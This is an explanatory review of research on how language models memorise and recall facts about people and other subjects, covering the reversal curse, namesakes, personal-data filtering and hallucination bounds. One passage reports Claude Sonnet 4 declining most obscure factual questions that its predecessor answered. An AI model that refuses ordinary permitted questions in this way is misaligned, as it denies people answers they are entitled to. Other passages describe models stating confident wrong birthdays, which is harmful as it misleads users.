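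A first token also narrows the possible answers. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. So Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong first token, such as "L" for London, to which the model had assigned about the same probability as the right one. They did this only for questions where the right token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the token only narrowed the options, the model should have been equally confident after either one. Instead, the four models were more confident after the right token on 60 to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

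That is clear evidence that some of the answers are stored, but not that most of them are. A model that always prefers the right start when it has stored the answer, and otherwise picks at random, would prefer the right start 60 to 67% of the time if it had stored only 20 to 33% of the answers. For the rest, the token may have helped just by narrowing the options.

WikiProfile is also limited because all its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. Even the subjects in the least viewed fifth have their own articles, and the facts come from the opening paragraphs. The figure of 95 to 98% therefore applies to fairly prominent encyclopedic facts, not to facts in general.

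### The reversal curse

The Oasis example, in which a model can get from the band to the club but not back, is a case of what researchers call the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in a sentence about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" that ends with the name Uriah Hawthorne. The training text stated each fact in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3 model with new wordings in both orders:

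| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the grader required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name. When tested in reverse, with the description given, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models, more data and extra training facts stated in both orders did not help. Yet GPT-3 reversed almost every statement correctly when the statement was in the prompt, so it understood the logic but could not apply it to statements it had learned in training.

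The likely reason is that next-token training works in one direction, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington trains the model to predict the film from the name. A question about who directed the film requires it to predict the name from the film, which the sentence gives it no practice in. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule:

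p(name | film) = p(film | name) × p(name) / p(film)

But nothing in training makes the model apply this rule, so it can raise the first term on the right without changing the left side.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained in one direction only, the right answer to a reverse question scores exactly the same as every wrong one. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found with random names.

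Training on both orders largely removes the problem. Golovneva and colleagues added reversed copies of biographies to the training data, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy in the two directions after training on both. That paper also finds that models fail because of the order of the text, not because they misunderstand how a relation and its inverse are connected. However, measurements in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggest that even after training that reduces the reversal curse, models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately.

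### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named a parent in response to 79% of these requests, which gave 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked it to name a child. Since it might name the celebrity's sibling instead, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

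The two percentages refer to different sets of questions, so they can't be compared directly. The 79% is a share of all 2,000 requests, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied. On those pairs, its score for naming the parent is 100% by construction.

This way of choosing pairs exaggerates the difference between the two directions. It removes every pair for which GPT-4 failed to name the parent, but keeps pairs for which it fails to name the child. Starting from parents and keeping only the pairs for which GPT-4 could name the child would have favoured the reverse direction instead. And if GPT-4 gave a wrong name for a parent, the reverse question about that name had no right answer.

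The results for GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-1 models are better evidence, because the pairs were selected using GPT-4's answers rather than theirs. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The Llama-1 models had no post-training, so training that discourages answers about people cannot explain their results. Some bias may remain, because the facts GPT-4 could supply are probably ones that web pages tend to state with the celebrity before the parent.

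The difference could come from the order in which documents name Tom Cruise and his mother. Most text that mentions both is probably about him and names her second. Berglund and colleagues suspect this is the reason, but they call the conclusion tentative because they could not check GPT-4's training data. The number of relevant documents cannot explain the difference, because the same documents are relevant whichever of the two the question asks for.

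The gap between direct and reverse questions is much smaller in WikiProfile than in either of these experiments. GPT-5 scores 82.9% on direct questions and 74.0% on reverse ones, and thinking narrows the gap from 9 points to 2. The invented facts appeared in only one order, whereas a fact from Wikipedia may appear in the opposite order on another page.

### Recognising an answer without recalling it

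Calderon and colleagues found that the gap between directions disappears in multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests a different explanation. They fine-tuned six models on the invented celebrities and asked for each person's name in two ways, once as an open question and once with four names to choose from, where random guessing would score 25%.

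| Order in training | Name correct, open question | Name correct, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row is surprising because these models did no better than chance at picking the right name from four options, even though they could nearly always produce it without the options. Lin and colleagues propose that a model tends to start from the names it sees and recall what it has stored about each. This works well in the first row, because the model can go from "Daphne Barrington" to her film and check it against the question. In the second row, the model has learned to go from descriptions to names, so it recalls nothing useful when it starts from a name.

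They found support for this by asking four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer. In 71 to 100% of cases, the fact began with a name. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him.

The same thing may happen in WikiProfile. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can recall who founded the band and find Bobby Paterson among them. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model stores the fact in some form, but it doesn't show that the model stores a link from Paterson to the band.

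### Right answers that a model never gives

The gap between recognition and recall can be very large. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three public models wrote with what a simple classifier could extract from their internal vectors. The study used about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions from EntityQuestions, on people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it had not come up.

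They then scored every candidate in four ways. Two scores use the probability that the model would write that answer, and a third uses the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from the classifier, which they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. To evaluate a scoring method on a question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

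One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 had a 76% probability of writing "BMW" and about 1% of writing "Volvo", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries. Its probabilities put only three of the eight pairs in the right order. The classifier put all eight in the right order. (With so few candidates, a random ranking would do the same one time in 15, so the average over all the questions is much better evidence than this example.)

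On average, the classifier scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge varies a lot between models. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not given that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

These answers are difficult to retrieve. Choosing the candidate with the highest classifier score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer. Because the method requires a lot of computation, Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the gap may differ in larger ones.

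Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, examined what happens inside a model when it fails to recall a fact that it can recall under another wording. Llama 2, for example, correctly completed a sentence giving Isaac Barrow's field of expertise as mathematics, but when asked for his professional field in a different way, it replied that this was unclear. The researchers collected many such pairs of wordings and recorded the model's leading prediction after each layer. Even at the layer where the right answer ranked first most often, it did so in only about 31% of the failures, compared with 78% of the successes. In most failures, then, the right answer never ranked first, although in some it did before later layers suppressed it.

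This is compatible with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their classifier was given each candidate answer. A model can hold enough information to identify the right answer when it is supplied, but not be able to retrieve it from the question alone.

The Barrow example could be consistent with WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. They compared overall results for the two wordings, so individual facts could still change from right to wrong if about as many changed from wrong to right.

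### Short and long replies

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on what else it has to write. It may give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measures how often this happens, using 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. The researchers wrote five questions about each topic with the help of a language model, then put them to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, first one at a time and then all five in a single request.

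Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions than in the longer reply. For a typical model, the two replies were both right or, more often, both wrong on 73 to 78% of the questions, and only one was right on the rest. Closed-book tests with one short question at a time therefore tend to overstate how reliably a model would give the same facts in a longer reply.

In the long replies, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. The earlier questions may also have tended to be about better-known facts, which could explain some of the drop.

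Right and wrong answers also came in streaks. After four right answers in a row, the models got the next one right 57% of the time, but after three wrong answers in a row, only 24% of the time. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. But the mix of popular and obscure topics could produce the same pattern even if no answer affected the next. Suppose that half the topics are popular and half are obscure, and that a model gets 60% of the questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones. Four right answers in a row almost always mean that the topic is popular, so the chance of a fifth is about 60%. Three wrong answers in a row suggest an obscure topic, so the chance that the next answer is right falls to about 24%.

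## Why obscure facts about people's lives are hard

Imagine a Norwegian footballer, Peder Nyholt, who played four seasons in the 1990s for Vestmark, a second-division club. Neither he nor the club exists. Suppose that 200 web pages mention him, most of them match reports and squad lists. A model that trained on every one of these pages would still find some questions about him much harder than others. The page counts below are made up, but plausible for a minor athlete:

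| Question | Could a model guess the answer? | Pages that state it |
|---|---|---|
| What is his nationality? | Yes, from his name or his league | 20, and most of the others imply it |
| Which club did he play for? | Rarely, because there are dozens of clubs | 190 |
| When was he born? | No | 3, all player databases |
| What is his mother's name? | Rarely, though she may share his surname | 0 or 1 |
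| Which school did he go to? | Sometimes, if his home town is small | 1, an interview in a local paper |

His name helps with all five questions, because hardly anyone else has it. If he had a common name like Jan Hansen, a model would also have to learn which pages about Jan Hansens are about him. A model that confused him with a namesake might still get his nationality right, since people with the same name often come from the same country, but it would usually get his club, birth date, mother and school wrong.

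### Facts that a model cannot guess

An *arbitrary fact*, such as a birthday, is one that nobody can work out from other facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) contrasts birthdays with simple ciphers, which follow a rule. A model that has learned a cipher's rule can encode a sentence it has never seen, but no rule leads from a name to a birthday, so the model must have seen the date in training to recall it.

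Some facts are more arbitrary than others, which makes them harder to guess. Li, who tried to test only facts that a model has to store, points out that a founding year almost certainly falls between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 options. Nyholt's career suggests that he was born between about 1960 and 1980, but that range contains about 7,300 dates, so a guess at his exact date of birth would almost certainly be wrong.

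His mother's name is easier to guess. Suppose that 70% of mothers share their child's surname, and that 3% of Norwegian women her age have the most common first name. Guessing that first name with his surname would then be right about 2% of the time, roughly 150 times as often as guessing his birth date. But fewer pages state her name, so a model has less chance of learning it.

Language models can often infer a person's gender and nationality from their name alone. AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models on this in *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*. The models got the gender of Florida voters right 96 to 99% of the time. For people on Wikipedia, the best model chose the right nationality from 166 options 76% of the time, whereas always answering "American" would have been right 27% of the time.

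The best model's answers for birth years were off by 15.0 years on average, hardly better than the 16.2 years one would get by answering 1970 for everybody. The other eight models with usable answers did worse than answering 1970 every time, often because they favoured round years such as 1900 or 1990.

Some of the nationalities may have come from memory, because most models train on Wikipedia. AlNuaimi and colleagues mention a case where a model also gave the person's exact birth date, which it could not have inferred from the name. But inference seems to explain most correct answers to this kind of question. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested this by sorting Americans by how common their surnames are. If Gemini 3.0 Flash had been recalling names to classify people by race and ethnicity, it should have done worse on rare surnames, but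 it was just as accurate for surnames that do not appear in the census list.

A correct answer about someone's gender or nationality is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised anything about that person. For the same reason, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) includes questions about people's spouses but not about their professions. There are relatively few professions, so a model can often guess correctly by picking a common one.

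Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tried to correct for guessing. The test takes a sentence about a fact such as a person's occupation and compares the true value with 100 values that belong to other people. It scores each value by how much more probable it becomes when the sentence names the person instead of saying "this person", then subtracts the average gain for made-up names that look similar. A fact counts as memorised only if the true value ranks first in all eleven wordings of the sentence.

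By this strict standard, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had memorised 38.8% of the facts about 100 well-known people and 22.4% of those about 100 lesser-known people. The facts were occupations, languages, birthplaces, genders and citizenships. If one successful wording was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. Fame therefore makes a difference even when the score excludes much of what could be guessed from a name.

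### How far fame carries a fact

Fame helps models recall some facts more than others. In Li's tests of institutions and places, the gap between knowing a subject's name and knowing its founding year grew from 4 percentage points for obscure subjects to over 25 for prominent ones. Fame plausibly helps less with spouses and birthdays too, since match reports repeat Nyholt's name and club but rarely give his birthday or mention his wife.

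A biography typically opens with the person's date of birth. Once someone is famous enough for many sites to carry their biography, the date may appear nearly as reliably as the name. The results in *Embers of Autoregression* support this. The researchers divided public figures into four groups by how often a large collection of web text mentions their names, then asked two models for their birthdays. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most frequently mentioned group and 23% of the least mentioned. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99% and 9%.

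GPT-4 correctly gave the singer Carrie Underwood's date of birth as March 10, 1983. For the cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on December 14, 1960, it gave November 16, 1960. Getting the year right is much easier than getting the day right, because a model can narrow down the year from the dates of someone's career.

Wikipedia gave the birthdays of everyone in this test, so a complete lack of documents doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used, so current models probably recall many more of these birthdays. The hardest cases now are probably people who, like Nyholt, have no article of their own.

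Parents seem harder to recall than birthdays, even for celebrities. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for celebrities' parents, it named a parent only 79% of the time, whereas it scored 99% on the birthdays of the most mentioned figures. The difference is only suggestive, because the two tests used different people and GPT-4 may have declined some requests about parents.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing different kinds of personal facts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. The model answered 5% of questions correctly for the people with the fewest Wikipedia views and 52% for those with the most. Fame therefore matters for such facts, but the figures combine all four relations, so they don't show which one it helps most.

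Models now recall basic personal facts about very famous people almost perfectly. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on 995 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia. All three recognised nearly everyone, and they gave the right gender and age more than 97% of the time. They were slightly less accurate, at 95 to 97%, on whether a person was still alive, perhaps because that can change after a model's training.

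Birth dates are apparently not inherently harder to learn than other facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers trained a small model on capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years, with equal exposure to each. When they tested the model with the kind of statement it had trained on, it got 98 to 99% of the facts right for every relation, including birth years.

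Birth years were even the easiest facts to get from the model with an unfamiliar request. When its earlier training had contained only plain statements, it answered 34% of such requests for birth years and less than 4% for any other kind of fact. When that training had presented other facts in five different forms, it answered at least 97% for every kind of fact. The test used years, and full dates carry more information, but the results suggest that models do badly on real people's birth dates mainly because the training text seldom states them.

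Recall also seems to depend on how close the name and the fact are in the text. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, studied older public models whose training text included an archive of company emails. The models were more likely to link a person to a contact detail when the two had appeared together more often and closer to each other. The same was true of general facts from Wikidata. Even the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, got only about 3% of the email addresses and 1% of the phone numbers right.

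The models did much better on the general facts, such as which country a town is in. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because contact details are harder to predict and the emails were poorer training text. Phone numbers are largely arbitrary, whereas a model can often guess a country from a town's name.

Language models seem to recall people's birthdays more easily than their parents' names. This may be partly because a biography usually gives the birth date right after the person's name, while the mother appears in a later paragraph about childhood, if at all. Having the birth date right after the name also helped recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies.

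### Which researchers models recognise

Li's questions about 345 computer scientists, which ask for each person's field and something connected with their work, such as a paper or a tool, show what kind of fame helps a model recognise someone. This is the average recognition rate across 140 models:

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100 to 499 | 78 | 16% |
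| 500 to 999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Recognition rises steadily with citations but is far from complete even in the most-cited group. Citations and the h-index, another measure of how much other researchers cite someone's papers, together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Nobody with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many researchers with more than 10,000 were below 25%.

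One reason is that a paper's citations don't always lead people to write about its author. Li found that researchers who had created a widely used tool, or who had a Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86%, however few citations they had. Others with similar numbers of citations averaged 34%. For example, every model recognised Tri Dao, whose FlashAttention method speeds up transformers, even though the database Li used listed only about 3,000 citations for him. People who use a tool write tutorials, documentation and blog posts about it, and these often mention who made it.

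The same explanation could account for differences between fields. Researchers in programming languages had an average recognition rate of 44%, compared with 18% for those in computer architecture, who had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that there are more tutorials and course materials on programming languages, but did not count them. The groups were small (43 and 32 researchers), so a few well-known individuals may also account for some of the gap.

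Recognising someone in this sense is much easier than knowing about their life. A model can pass the test by naming a well-known tool the person made, so the test favours people who have made one. The model can learn that connection from tutorials, but they don't give the researcher's birthday.

### People who share a name

"Where was Michael Jordan educated?" has no single right answer, as Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, point out. Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021), in *Namesakes*, list a basketball player, a computer scientist and an actor among the people with that name. A model that gets such a question has to settle, in effect, on one of them. We can write the probability of an answer as a sum over the people who share the name:

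p(answer | name) = sum over people of p(person | name) × p(answer | person)

Suppose two people share a name, and 990 of every 1,000 mentions of it are about the more famous one. If the model weighs the two people by mentions, it gives the less famous person's birthday a probability of about 1%, even if it has memorised the date perfectly. At temperature 0, it will always give the famous person's birthday. Adding a detail to the question, such as "the footballer who played for Vestmark", can raise the probability the model assigns to the less famous person and lead it to give the right date.

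Models can also mix up names that are only similar. The models in *When the Text Is Silent* reliably took slightly misspelled names to mean the famous people they resembled. This helps when someone has made a typo, but not when the name belongs to somebody else. A shared first name can mislead a model too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses a question whose answer is Elvis Perkins, a singer and the son of an actor. GPT-4 answered Elvis Presley, missing the detail about the father, which rules Presley out.

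Li tried to measure how much a common name matters. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognised 23% of those with common East Asian names and 45% of those with distinctive names. Eric Mitchell, who led the work on a popular training method and has about 15,000 citations, reached only 57%. Li attributes this to the many web pages about other people with the same name, including a film director.

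The true effect of a common name is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Citation databases also confuse people who share a name. When Li looked closely at 20 researchers, some seemed highly cited but little known because the database had credited them with the work of chemists or doctors with the same names. Researchers with common names may therefore have fewer citations than the database lists, in which case Li compared them with people who were better known. The 345 researchers also seem to include 59 whose questions Li later removed because another well-cited researcher had exactly the same name, so a model could not be sure whom Li meant.

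Models can also merge several people into one. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people, and asked models to write a biography for each name. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. Another biography combined facts about three people named John Hemming. Each statement was true of one of them, so an ordinary fact check gave the biography 100%, but only 71% of the statements were true of the same man.

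The models were given passages from Wikipedia, so this was not a closed-book test. They still mixed people up, even though the passages' titles often identified the person. They would probably have done worse from memory, without the titles to help. But these models date from 2023 or earlier, and even then ChatGPT made far fewer of these mistakes than the public models.

Confusion with famous namesakes is probably not the main reason models fail on questions about obscure people. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where their Llama model produced its answer, then measured how much its predictions changed. If the model had confused an obscure person with a famous one, its wrong answer should have depended strongly on the name. For the least viewed subjects, only 1% of answers were wrong and depended strongly on the name, while 94% were wrong and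 depended little on it. The model seems to have usually stored almost nothing under the name, about either the right person or a namesake.

The 1% may be somewhat too low, because Cheang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as depending on the name only if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. For the most viewed subjects, 14% of all answers were wrong in this way. These errors need not involve a namesake. A model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because so many pages mention him and the city together.

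### Personal data that developers remove or protect

A model can also fail on a question about someone's life because its developer removed personal data from the training text or trained the model to decline questions about people. In a closed-book test, both look as if the model never memorised the fact, although a model that declines to answer may still have stored it.

European law gives developers a reason to do both. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model has memorised someone's name with their date of birth or address, the model itself is personal data. Regulators disagree on this. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark contend that models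 store statistical relationships between tokens rather than personal data. The European Data Protection Board says that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous.

People in the EU can ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages under their names, and the company can comply by changing its index. A model has no index entry that its developer could delete to remove a birthday, and retraining it without the relevant pages is expensive. Staufer notes that providers therefore typically rely on other measures, such as filters that block certain outputs, but these leave the fact in the parameters.

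Outsiders usually have to infer from test results what a developer has removed. In Staufer's tests, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had memorised 6.9% of the facts about lesser-known people, compared with 13.5% for a Mistral model with 7 billion. For 46 of the 100 people, the larger model had memorised none of the five facts about them. When Staufer asked the larger model's post-trained version about five of these people and added hints from their Wikipedia pages, it gave only generalities.

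Staufer suggests that the developer filtered the training text or removed duplicates from it. Either is possible, but removing duplicates is common practice and isn't specific to privacy. A model's size is also a poor guide to its score on this test. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 18.7% of the facts about lesser-known people, while the 8-billion-parameter version had memorised 22.4%. Staufer doesn't suggest that anyone filtered the larger model's training text.

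Staufer also found that post-training raised Llama's scores on every kind of fact except gender, where the score fell almost to zero. Staufer suspects that the developer had added safety constraints. This evidence is weak too, because the test subtracts whatever can be guessed from similar names, and a person's gender is usually obvious from the name, so little remains to measure. Post-trained models don't avoid the subject in general, since the ones AlNuaimi and colleagues tested stated people's genders readily and almost always correctly.

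It is easier to show that models decline questions that similar models answer. On Li's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At the fifth of the seven levels of obscurity, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The newer model may well have stored most of the facts the older one could give, but as Li acknowledges, the scores don't prove this. One way to test it would be to give the newer model a passage that stops just before the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did in their work.

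These refusals don't seem to be mainly about privacy. Half of Li's fifth-level questions are about researchers, and the other half are about institutions, places and similar subjects. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question about a researcher, it must also have declined well over half of the others to reach 85%. It was apparently cautious about obscure facts of any kind.

Post-training can also lower scores even when models don't refuse to answer questions about people. Yuan and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, using questions on 20 subject areas. The 180-billion-parameter Falcon model's score fell from 55.0% to 51.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's fell from 42.6% to 30.8%. A model that fails to give someone's birthday after post-training may therefore have lost some of its general ability to recall facts.

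### People compared with bridges and journals

Of these causes, the shortage of documents probably matters most. *Embers of Autoregression* asked GPT-4 only for birthdays, which are equally arbitrary for everyone, and the model's accuracy still ranged from 23% to 99% depending on how often the web mentions the person. A shortage does more harm when the fact is arbitrary, because a model that hasn't learned the fact can't work it out. If only three pages give Nyholt's birth date and nationality, a model will often miss the date but can usually guess the nationality.

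These two causes aren't specific to people and apply equally to bridges. The year a minor bridge opened is nearly as arbitrary as the year a minor footballer was born, and opening years were among the facts that models recalled unusually poorly in Li's tests.

Dates are easier to recall when ordinary text repeatedly contains clues to them, as it does for journals' founding years. Models did unusually well on these, which Li attributes to citations. Many citations also give a volume number, which can be used to estimate the founding year. If a journal publishes one volume a year and volume 45 came out in 2020, it probably began in 1976. Match reports contain no similar recurring clue to a footballer's birthday.

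Places and works of art can share names, just as people can. Li had to rewrite questions about a town named Putnam, since there are several, and about paintings titled "Madonna and Child". But the problem seems more common with people. Li's final check found ambiguous names in 59 of the 345 questions about researchers (17%) and 29 of the 557 questions from Wikidata (5%). By then, Li had already added details such as a country or year to many of the Wikidata questions. The questions about researchers also specified computer science, and Li had left out many of the most common names, so people's names in general are probably even more ambiguous.

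Only the legal protection of personal data is specific to facts about people, and its effect on scores is the hardest to measure. Models' general caution affects their answers about all obscure facts, and testers can reduce it. When Epoch AI told models to guess, the share of questions they declined fell below 1% on average. But telling a model to guess can't restore a fact that its developer has removed from the training text.

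Facts about people's lives are also written down less often than facts about bridges. The opening of a bridge is a public event, and a local newspaper or an official record usually gives the date. Many people's birthdays, and the names of their mothers and schools, never appear on a public page. A larger model might learn Nyholt's birth date from three player databases, but extra capacity won't help it recall his mother's name if no page gives it.

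## Guessing or admitting ignorance

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading public model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They told it to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

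If the model had stored one date firmly, right or wrong, it would probably have repeated it. Three different dates suggest that it had spread its probability thinly over many dates, so each reply was little better than a random draw. "I don't know" would have been a better answer. The paper gives a statistical explanation of why pretraining leads to such hallucinations (plausible false statements presented as fact), and argues that post-training fails to remove them because of how testers grade models.

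### Judging statements and generating them

A model that generates only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning a language model into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, some of them valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Half of the classifier's test examples are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model trains on. The other half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

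err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is the classifier's error rate. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of real text those statements make up.

In the proof, half of the test examples are valid and half are errors, so twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of valid text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.

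- Suppose it accepts a share s of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with a probability of at least s.
- Suppose it rejects a share r of the valid text. The model then gives the rejected statements a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must account for at least r − δ − |V|/|E|.

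Adding the two amounts gives the result, which matters most when errors greatly outnumber valid statements, as they do for birthdays. If the training text doesn't reveal someone's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the other 364, and a model with a small δ that names a date will usually be wrong.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would lower its average prediction error. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show a related kind of calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning,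 a form of post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how many errors to expect in a simpler case, where a model generates statements without being given a question. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The web probably mentions her lunch at most once.

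We can estimate how often facts missing from a collection of text would come up, even though we can't count them, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we hide one training example at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when no other example states it. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

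Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions. Their *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data (not counting "I don't know"), divided by the total number of training examples. Because the rate is a share of examples rather than people, it can be low even when most people appear only once. If 800 of 1,000 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 200 each give a different person's, the rate is 20%, although 200 of the 201 people appear only once.

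For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where

- err is the probability of a wrong answer to a question that comes up as often in the test as in training;
- sr is the singleton rate;
- min|E| is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest;
- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm;
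- δ is the calibration gap, now measured over answers to questions.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, there are 100 million training examples and every birthday has 364 wrong dates. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 0.0146. The error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least about 18% of the questions wrong. The third term is larger when there are fewer examples. With 1 million examples the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ, and with 10,000 it is negative, so it gives no useful minimum for the error rate.

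A calibrated model can come close to this bound. Kalai and colleagues prove that some training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, which is about 0.201 in the example. A model that memorised every birthday in the training data and picked a random date for everyone else would have roughly that error rate. The errors in the bound therefore come from people whose birthdays the training data never mentions. The bound uses the people who appear once only to estimate how often those unmentioned people will come up.

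### Where the bound applies

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no mistakes, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the model has trained on questions like those in the test. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The bound also allows for a model that perfectly recalls everything it has seen, but real models don't, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented people who had only one biography.

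The theorem also assumes that all possible answers are equally likely and unrelated to the answers to other questions. That assumption suits birthdays, but a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, so its error rate on nationalities could be well below the singleton rate.

The bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that several websites usually list each academic paper, so models must invent references for some other reason, such as limited capacity.

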